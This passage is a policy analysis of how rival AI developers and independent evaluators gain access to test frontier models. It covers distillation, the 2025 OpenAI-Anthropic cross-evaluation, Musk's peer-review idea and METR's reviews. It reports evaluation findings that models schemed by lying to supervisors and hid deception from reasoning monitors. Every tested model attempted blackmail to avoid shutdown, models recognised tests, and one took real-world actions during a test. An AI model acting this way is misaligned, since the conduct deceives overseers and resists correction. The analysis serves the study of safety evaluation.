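The fourth step works on one small piece of text, or token, at a time. The student assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one the teacher chose. For an answer of *T* tokens, the training process tries to reduce the average penalty:

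penalty = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₜ) / *T*

Here each *p* is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's token at that position, and *T* is the last position. After the minus sign is applied, a token that the student gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, while one it gave a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.1. Over many thousands of answers, the student learns the teacher's way of solving problems without the expense of discovering it.

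Deeper access makes it more efficient to train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token learns how likely each alternative was, as well as which token the teacher produced. The access that helps an evaluator estimate how often a model behaves dangerously would therefore also help a rival copy it.

### The scale of the alleged copying

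In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it had a policy interest in them because it used the episode to argue for tighter export controls on AI chips.

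The total works out at fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks. A whole company's volume is not a reliable sign of copying either. The DeepSeek campaign was only five times the size of the 30,000-answer search that a black-box tester needs to catch a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers. A developer could set query limits for rivals, but a limit low enough to prevent all useful copying might also prevent a thorough search for rare failures.

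American companies have copied from one another too. Elon Musk told a federal court in California that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, according to Particle.news' *Musk Acknowledges xAI Used OpenAI Outputs to Train Grok in Federal Testimony*. OpenAI's terms forbid this practice, known as distillation, but its legality is unsettled. A law that let rivals test each other's models would give xAI the right to test OpenAI's.

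The objection has limits, because refusing rivals that identify themselves does little to stop determined copiers. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and the companies it accused allegedly got in through false accounts. The risk also depends on what the rival is allowed to test. A rival that may ask the ordinary model only an agreed set of questions about weapons and self-harm will mostly collect refusals, which are of little use for building a better coding assistant. The risk is higher when the rival chooses its own prompts, and highest when it also receives reasoning traces or a model without safeguards.

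A law on access to AI models would need to separate testing from copying, and the drug precedent offers little help with that. A generic company buys samples so that it can sell a copy, and Congress wanted that copy on the market once the patents allowed it, so the CREATES Act did not need to separate the two.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Developers can also keep a model away from rivals by not putting it on general sale. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but at first refused to release it publicly because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. An attacker could have used it to break into systems faster than their owners could repair them.

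Anthropic instead gave Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. It named 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model. OpenAI was not among the named partners.

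This looks much like the closed distribution of a risky drug such as Thalomid. The manufacturer chooses who may handle the product and gives a safety reason that is at least partly sound, but the arrangement also keeps the product from some competitors. In both cases, an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the motive is safety and how much is blocking competitors.

But Anthropic did not exclude all rivals. Google, which trains its own frontier models, received Mythos, though for defensive security work rather than to evaluate the model. Celgene, by contrast, allegedly refused one generic company after another. Mylan also needed Thalomid to launch its generic version, while OpenAI did not need Mythos to launch its next model.

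The safety claims also had different backing, since the FDA required the restrictions on Thalomid and Revlimid, while Anthropic drew up its own list. A rival that Anthropic turned away had no equivalent of a covered product authorization to show that its precautions were adequate.

In one respect, a developer can be more generous with access than a drug company. Once Celgene had shipped its capsules, it would have had to trust Mylan to store them properly. Mythos stays on computers that Anthropic controls, so the company can record every query and withdraw access within minutes. That makes supervised testing by a rival easier to arrange, though the rival would still keep what it learned.

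### How often developers have refused rivals

No frontier developer is publicly known to have asked to run safety tests on a rival's released model and been plainly refused. The closest case is the August 2025 dispute, when Anthropic cut off access that OpenAI was using partly for safety comparisons. But Anthropic objected to competing development and said that safety evaluation could continue. OpenAI is not known to have asked for access to Mythos. Developers also routinely publish rivals' benchmark scores beside their own at model launches, which would be hard to do if refusals were common.

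Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they do not share unreleased models with one another. In July 2026, Musk proposed giving rivals a week or two of early access to such models so that "competitors can keep each other honest", with the government stepping in only if a company ignored a problem that a rival had found. xAI does not belong to the forum, and given Musk's testimony, other developers have some reason to hesitate before giving it early access to a model.

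Refusals could easily be missing from the public record. Requests between companies are private, and the standard contracts of both Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to arbitration, where rulings seldom become public. Some researchers may read the terms and never ask for access. A rival also has less reason to complain than a generic drug company did, because it can release its own product without the test.

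Even so, a legislator who wanted to compel access for rivals would have much less evidence than the sponsors of the CREATES Act, who could cite the FDA's list of 164 inquiries. Only one case involving safety testing between frontier developers is publicly known, and it is disputed.

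## When rivals tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement. They published the results together on August 27, the same month that Anthropic cut OpenAI off. Each company applied its own internal safety tests to models the other had already released, which makes the exercise the best public evidence of what one frontier developer can learn about another's models.

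### The 2025 exercise

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that then powered ChatGPT. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the Claude models can run with or without such reasoning. OpenAI used the Claude models through the public API. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models because they would have interfered with the tests, so the testers had slightly more access than ordinary customers.

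The table gives the main results. The results of Anthropic's tests are taken from a third-party summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

| Tester | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether a model puts its operator's instructions ahead of a user's | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly at protecting a password; the Claude models did best when instructions conflicted |
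| OpenAI | Resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards | Reasoning models from both companies mostly held; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed more often |
| OpenAI | Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | The Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| OpenAI | Scheming, such as lying about a task | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall; the two companies' models were almost level |
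| Anthropic | Cooperation with misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) | Every model showed some; Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most often came to endorse a simulated user's delusions |
| Anthropic | Needless refusals | About 4 per cent for o3 in extreme cases, under 1 per cent for Sonnet 4 |

These scores are out of date. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out, and newer models have since replaced all six tested models. The companies' testing methods still matter because any developer that tests a competitor's model will face the same choices.

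OpenAI built its scheming tests with Apollo Research. The tests placed each model in 13 simulated work settings. In one, the model could obtain a powerful tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it. OpenAI ran each setting 100 times, counted the runs in which the model schemed, and averaged the 13 rates. This average doesn't show whether the scheming was concentrated in a few settings. A model that schemed in 90 runs of one setting and never in the others would score 6.9 per cent, almost the same as a model that schemed in seven runs of every setting. OpenAI therefore also counted how many settings each model had with a rate of zero, how many below 5 per cent, and how many below 50 per cent.

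The hallucination tests show how a rival can influence the ranking of models through its choice of measure, without saying anything false. OpenAI asked factual questions with web browsing switched off. On one set, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but the Claude models declined far more questions. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer. One answers 30 of 100 questions and makes 15 mistakes, while the other answers 96 and makes 48. A tester who counts mistakes would rank the first higher, and one who counts correct answers would rank the second higher. OpenAI reported both figures, but its summary stressed that refusals make a model less useful and recommended "specific attention" to the problem for Claude.

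To test whether safeguards could be bypassed, OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, for a total of roughly 1,200 prompts. An automated grader scored the answers, and the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader tended to count tactful refusals as failures, most often with Claude. If OpenAI had published the automatic scores without checking them, it would have accidentally understated its competitor's safety.

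Anthropic relied more on automation. Agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic's researchers also built fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could do something harmful, such as leak documents. Every model they tested would attempt blackmail to keep itself running when a scenario gave it a clear chance and a strong incentive.

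### What each company learned

In *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Zeff (2025) described the aim of the exercise as finding blind spots in each company's own tests. It was a modest success by that standard.

OpenAI treated most of what it learned as confirmation. Anthropic's findings on misuse and sycophancy matched problems OpenAI was already working on, and the strong results for o3 agreed with its internal ones. The new material was mainly in scenarios OpenAI had not prioritized, including whistleblowing, conversations about spirituality and what Anthropic called "bizarre behavior". OpenAI did not name a serious flaw that its own tests had missed. Such an admission would have been embarrassing, which gave it some reason not to make one, but it did publish other unflattering results.

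OpenAI's tests gave Anthropic more specific leads. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning switched on than with it off. It was also harder to catch than o3 by reading its reasoning, because o3 usually wrote plainly that it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often deceived without mentioning deception. A developer that reads a model's reasoning to detect bad behaviour would want to know this. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether Anthropic already knew.

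### The limits both companies stated

OpenAI warned that differences in access, and its much greater familiarity with its own models, ruled out exact comparisons. Many of its tests also began as attacks on OpenAI models. For the test of conflicting instructions, people had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models misbehave, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude. This selection favours Claude, and OpenAI said it was part of the reason it expected Claude to score well. OpenAI added that other models might have weaknesses the test did not cover. It had developed almost all the scheming scenarios in the same way, against its own models.

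The two companies' products also work differently. OpenAI lets business customers instruct its models through a separate developer message, which Claude did not offer. OpenAI left this feature out of its tests to make the comparison fairer, although its models performed better with it. Anthropic ran most of its tests through a text-based set-up that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice and may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some of Anthropic's tests also depended on writing the start of a model's answer for it, which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do.

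Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score much of the output, which may have introduced bias. Both companies stressed that their scenarios were artificial. OpenAI found that o3 and Opus 4 sometimes recognised a scenario as a test, which makes their results harder to interpret.

Practice or help from the developer's engineers would reduce some of these problems. A law that gave rivals only an account would leave most of them in place.

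### The agreement the two companies abandoned

OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed a more formal arrangement, first reported in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news brief, summarises its account of the terms, which came from people familiar with the talks. Earlier in 2026 the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models for vulnerabilities and potential dangers. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones. Each also promised not to retain the other's data during testing.

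A signed agreement would have been valuable mainly for the permission it gave, since either company could already buy access to the other's models. It would have removed the doubt about whether a rival's safety tests broke Anthropic's rule on competing products. It might also have stopped either side from withdrawing when a result was embarrassing.

The promise on data would have eased worries about distillation if "data" included the models' answers. But a tester that deletes the answers cannot easily prove what it found, so the companies would have needed a way to preserve evidence of a serious failure. The agreement also would not have covered the models that developers use internally before release, which now worry evaluators most.

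The reason the deal failed is not public. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article on an investment site, relies on a summary by the podcast The AI Daily Brief, according to which "the deal was abandoned for unknown reasons". Ehsan's explanation is that a company that opens its model to a rival reveals its weaknesses immediately, while the safety benefit is shared by everyone. This is plausible, but it is his inference, not something The Information reported. The lawyers may equally have disagreed over publication, or the companies may have had more urgent work.

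Antitrust law gives companies another reason to be cautious about such pacts. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

### Musk's proposal for review before release

In July 2026, Elon Musk proposed a week or two of early access, which would cover the unreleased models that this agreement left out. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk also wanted the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. He wanted the scheme to begin "immediately". He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could tell whether a model was fit for release.

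Musk returned to the idea at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September. Abdullahi (2026), in *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan*, lists Musk's intended participants as xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies. Musk compared the present system to "grading your own homework". According to 李, in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, which includes an abridged Chinese transcript, he argued that developers become blind to their own mistakes, as writers do when they proofread their own books. He also worried that developers tune their models to pass familiar tests, which is harder to do when several companies bring different tests. He took as his example the American film industry, which set up its own ratings system to head off government censorship. He accepted that Congress might eventually create a regulator.

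The idea attracted some support. Ehsan reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called it "the smartest safety idea in months". Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, had already called for more testing between rivals in 2025. Other industry leaders preferred different arrangements:

- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight to test models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).
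- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower development and evaluation by third parties. 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) notes that Musk agreed with him about the danger without adopting his whole plan.
- Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the same summit that safety was first of all an engineering problem.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was meanwhile working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the talks had been under way for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Such talks still fall far short of giving a competitor an unreleased model.

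Musk left many details open. Abdullahi describes a shared set of tests that every company could run, while in 李's transcript each company brings its own. Results from a shared set are easier to compare, but it is also easier to train models for those tests. Musk also did not say who would decide whether a concern was serious enough to delay a release, or whether rivals would get versions with safeguards removed.

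A week or two is also short, given that METR's attack on part of Anthropic's monitoring system took three weeks. The workload would be heavy. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez counted four companies that had released new models within the previous month. If Musk's five American companies and three Chinese ones each released one model a month and reviewed all the others' models, they would have to complete 8 × 7 = 56 reviews a month. Assigning two or three reviewers to each model would be more realistic, but somebody would have to choose the reviewers.

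Musk responded to the concern about distillation by saying that any attempt to copy a model would show up in the testing logs. Logs would probably be enough to detect crude copying on a large scale, but they are less useful against a competitor that learns something useful from a few hundred well-chosen prompts, because those would look like a test.

Chinese participation raises further problems. Musk wants the scheme to spread worldwide soon and considers China's involvement essential, according to 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺* (2026). Anthropic is unlikely to offer early access to the Chinese developers it has accused of copying Claude. Some Chinese companies let anyone download their models, such as Kimi K3, so American rivals can test those models after release without permission. Testing before release would still require the Chinese developer to trust its rivals, as an American company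 would have to.

Musk cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to act, but his scheme would not have prevented it, because it happened during internal testing.

### Amazon and Fable 5

In a June 2026 dispute close to what Musk later described, another company reported a weakness, the developer allegedly failed to fix it, and the government stepped in. Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk* (2026) gives a short account. Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on June 10. Within about three days, the US government issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using it. Anthropic decided it could not guarantee compliance and withdrew Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 worldwide.

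The government said it acted because Amazon had found that Fable 5's guardrails could be broken and Anthropic had refused to deal with the problem before launch. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that testers could reproduce it in other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The government promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic patched the model. Both models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026).

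Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, but it also develops competing models. Nothing in this account suggests that it exaggerated the finding or asked for the order. But after a report from one company with a commercial interest, a competitor's best models were withdrawn for more than two weeks, and the public had no independent assessment of how serious the weakness was.

Anthropic's defence depended on how well the same method worked on GPT-5.5. If it worked equally well there, restricting Fable 5 alone did little for safety and sent customers to a competitor. The government had a stronger case if the method worked much better on Fable 5 or drew more dangerous help from it. An evaluator with access to both models could have run the same attack on each and reported the difference, perhaps within days. The FDA was the neutral evaluator in the drug disputes, but Anthropic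 had no comparable way to challenge Amazon's finding before the order took effect.

### Whether rivals are the best testers

Rivals are capable testers. OpenAI found Anthropic's tests valuable, and each company produced results on the other's models within about two months. But the 2025 exercise only partly supports the claim that rivals are the *most* able testers. They know less than the developer about how a particular model works, and they made errors in grading and set-up that the developer's own staff would have been less likely to make.

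Much of the benefit also came from unfamiliar tests, which a rival can contribute without access to the model. Anthropic released evaluation materials for others to use, and Musk has suggested making the testing tools open source. OpenAI said that the evaluations were "overall straightforward to run" and that independent bodies such as CAISI and AISI could help standardise them. An independent evaluator could therefore collect tests from every developer and run them on each new model without giving competitors access to it. This would work less well for tests that their writers must continually adjust, or that need more computing power than the evaluator has.

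The evidence on bias is mixed. In 2025 each company reported some results that favored its rival. OpenAI reported that Claude was better at following its operator's instructions, and Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 in most respects. But both companies had volunteered, and each knew the other was about to publish. Companies forced to cooperate during a price war or a stock market listing might judge each other less fairly.

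Rivals would have reasons to exaggerate the problems they found in each other's models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reported in June 2026 that both companies were preparing to go public and that their executives were pressing advisers for information about each other's plans. A damaging safety report shortly before a share sale could cost a rival billions of dollars. Altman has since said that OpenAI will not list in 2026, so the two companies would no longer be going public at the same time, but they are still competitors.

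Rivals would also have reasons to go easy on each other. If OpenAI publishes a harsh report on Claude, Anthropic can do the same to the next GPT model, and both may conclude that mild reports are safer. Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* describes an alliance the two companies formed "in the interest of self-preservation" as the government prepared its rules for evaluating models. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers could end up certifying each other, which would make it harder for smaller companies to enter the market and would not make anyone safer.

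These two biases do not cancel out, and leniency is harder to detect. If a rival says it has broken a model's safeguards, anyone with the same access can repeat the attack, but if it says it found nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it searched thoroughly. A scheme that relied on competitors would therefore need someone to check the clean reports as well as the alarming ones, for example by planting a known weakness in a test version of the model and seeing whether the reviewers reported it.

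### Liability after a warning

Musk expects companies to take a rival's warning seriously. If a company released a model after a competitor had raised a red flag and harm resulted, he said, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan thinks this liability makes voluntary testing between rivals unstable, because the first company to accept it acquires a written record of known risks that a company staying out avoids. He thinks a rule binding everyone would remove the disadvantage of going first.

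Both men probably overstate the effect. In an American negligence suit, a warning helps the plaintiff show that the company knew of a danger, and it may increase the damages. But the plaintiff must still show that the company acted unreasonably and that this caused the harm. A developer that investigated a warning and fixed the problem, or recorded good reasons for thinking it minor, could be in a better position than one that had never looked. Developers already create evidence that they knew of dangers through their own tests, some of which they publish, so they would not avoid it by turning rivals away.

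A rival's warning differs from an internal one mainly because the developer cannot control its wording or keep it private. This makes the warning harder to ignore, but also open to abuse. A competitor could send dozens of minor warnings before every launch, knowing that each might later appear in court. A compulsory scheme would spread this burden across all developers, but it would still need a standard for what counts as a warning. The standard could require the rival to supply the prompts, the model's answers and the number of attempts, so that the developer or an independent evaluator could reproduce the result before anyone had to delay a release.

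## Independent evaluators who depend on the developer's consent

An independent evaluator has no competing model to improve, so most of the commercial objections to testing by rivals don't apply to it. But it still needs the developer's permission for any access beyond what an ordinary customer gets. Apart from a few recent laws, no rule entitles METR or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to that additional access, so they have to negotiate for it.

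### How evaluators obtain access

There is no standard procedure for giving independent evaluators access to models. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Sometimes the evaluator designs a study and companies agree to take part, as four did in METR's pilot of early 2026. Other times the developer wants an outside opinion on its own arguments. For example, Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them.

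According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its most recent assessment but received free use of the company's models. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and free usage, and it also relies on this support for research and engineering. A dispute with one of these companies could therefore disrupt METR's other work as well as a single report.

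Government testers also depend on consent. AISI tests models before release under voluntary arrangements. The US body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, covering major new models before and after release. Smaller evaluators tend to specialise. Apollo Research focuses on deceptive behaviour and SecureBio on biological risks. In October 2026 Anthropic named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

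Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators who get permission typically have days rather than weeks to test a model, and that Apollo and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A few days is enough to run existing tests, but with a month an evaluator can also design tests for the particular model, repeat a surprising result and check whether a low score came from the model or from a bug in the test.

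Most evaluators can only query the model, though they can sometimes see its written reasoning, and they often cannot verify what the developer tells them about it. They also need continued access to the same version, because they cannot repeat a test on a model the developer has replaced.

AISI has had deeper access than most evaluators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

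A tester with access only to the safeguarded public version might not have seen this behaviour. But the harm happened during an evaluator's own test, which gives developers a fair reason for caution. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic is the best-documented case of deeper access, and METR's October 2026 review shows what an evaluator can conclude from documents alone. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low. It reasoned that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's monitoring would probably limit the damage if it had.

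Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR adjusted some wording after the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

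Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they attributed that level mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk.

Access to the internal report changed part of METR's assessment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR was still reading a document that Anthropic had written, and could not look for problems the company had failed to notice or record.

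METR can check claims about capability more independently. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) used non-public evidence from the company and its own measurements of how long a software task Claude models can complete. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it.

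METR had much more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included training data on computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

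METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

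Readers can check only part of this. The main public evidence is a benchmark index, on which METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR had secured the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some items were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

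The terms of three METR projects in 2026 differed considerably:

| Project | What METR worked from | Developers' control over publication | What they removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four companies, February to March | Internal models, with their raw reasoning | No right to approve the report | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says so |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Right to veto or redact | Nothing |
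| Research acceleration, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Right to redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing when it had the strongest legal control. It removed a great deal in the November project, where it had less control, probably because that project used far more sensitive material. More access can therefore make an evaluator better informed while the public sees a smaller share of the evaluator's evidence.

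### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over publication. Its account of the talks relied mainly on two anonymous sources.

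The companies said they were worried about leaks. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, hears its staff talk and may later work at a rival. One of the sources said the companies had discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Both measures would have drawbacks. Staff may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. A ban on working with several companies at once would leave each evaluator more dependent on a single developer and hinder comparisons between companies, which were the purpose of METR's pilot. If the evaluator had enough qualified people, a waiting period for individuals and separate teams for each company would protect secrets with fewer drawbacks.

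The companies seem to have softened their position during the talks. According to sources cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved forward by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve reports by newer firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts.

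These replies partly confirm the story. A company that must approve a report before it is published has editorial control, even if it intends only to correct mistakes. New evaluators are also the least able to resist this requirement, since they lack the reputation to risk losing the developer's business and have little experience of what other contracts allow.

Redacting trade secrets is easier to justify, but it can still affect the safety findings. One person with experience of such work told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. Knowing a developer's training methods, for example, helps a competitor build a better model and helps an evaluator judge whether the developer taught its model to behave well or only to pass the tests.

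Payment creates a separate problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But it is paying Accenture to evaluate it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), and it acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would make evaluators less likely to lose their next contract over a harsh report, but it would not remove the need for the developer's consent to access its models.

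### The White House and the UK institute

A government can also ask a developer to withhold its consent. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report of September 24 that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official explained the policy by saying "Because they're American companies", and said the aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

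Anthropic appears to have complied. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying the model was available only to a group of US organisations. The company said it was working with the government to widen access to domestic and international partners. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. OpenAI declined to comment, and it is not publicly known whether the company withheld anything.

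The security argument had some merit, since every additional tester adds some risk of a leak and Anthropic had restricted the first Mythos model for similar reasons. But AISI had good reason to examine the next version because of what it had found when testing Mythos 5. Any delay also mattered, because Anthropic had already given the new version to other organisations.

Better contracts would not fix the weakness shown by this episode. AISI has government backing and an established relationship with the developers, yet it lost access to a model because another government asked Anthropic to withhold it. A British law requiring access might have helped AISI, but it could also have left Anthropic with conflicting demands from two governments.

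### The call for a safe harbour

Many evaluators have no contract with a developer at all. Academics and independent researchers usually test released models through ordinary accounts, under terms that forbid them to bypass safeguards. In March 2024 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre at MIT proposed that developers offer two kinds of protection:

- a legal safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws;
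- a technical safe harbour, which protects those testers from losing their accounts, for example by letting a trusted third party vouch for them in advance.

More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal, which was much more modest than a duty to supply because these researchers already had access and mostly wanted to keep it. The proposal would also have let them choose their own questions and publish without the developer's approval.

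California's expert report on frontier AI favoured a safe harbour in 2025. But none of the five developers whose terms Davidson and colleagues compared that November had adopted one, 20 months after the open letter. Researchers also sought an exemption from the ban on circumventing digital locks in US copyright law. The US Copyright Office declined to recommend one in October 2024, largely because the researchers' problems came from the companies' control of accounts.

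Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower version that covers only testers who follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which a careless tester harms someone and nobody has to pay. The Mythos 5 incident shows why this condition matters. If a test damages an outside organisation's systems, that organisation should still be able to sue the tester, even if Anthropic has promised not to.

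### What behavioural tests cannot establish

Even an evaluator with generous access to a model may be unable to confirm a developer's strongest claims. A behavioural test can show that a model is dangerous, as AISI's test did, because one clear failure is enough. It is much harder to show that a model would never sabotage its developer or evade control, because the evaluator sees only how the model behaved in the situations tested.

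The difficulty is worse if the model can recognise a test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would commit sabotage in real use, and that such a model would recognise the tests and pass them nine times out of ten. A safe model always passes. After a clean result, the chance that the model is unsafe is:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9.1 per cent

The clean result has barely reduced the original 10 per cent. If an unsafe model passed only one time in ten, the same calculation would give about 1.1 per cent. The test's value therefore depends heavily on how often an unsafe model would pass it, and the evaluator cannot learn this from the clean result. Running more tests of the same kind does not help much if the model recognises them all.

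Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges among its limitations that its models may recognise evaluations more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks.

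Better evidence could come from the model's internals, its training history and records of how it behaves in ordinary use, but the methods for using such evidence are immature. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible and that the best current practice was at the lowest level.

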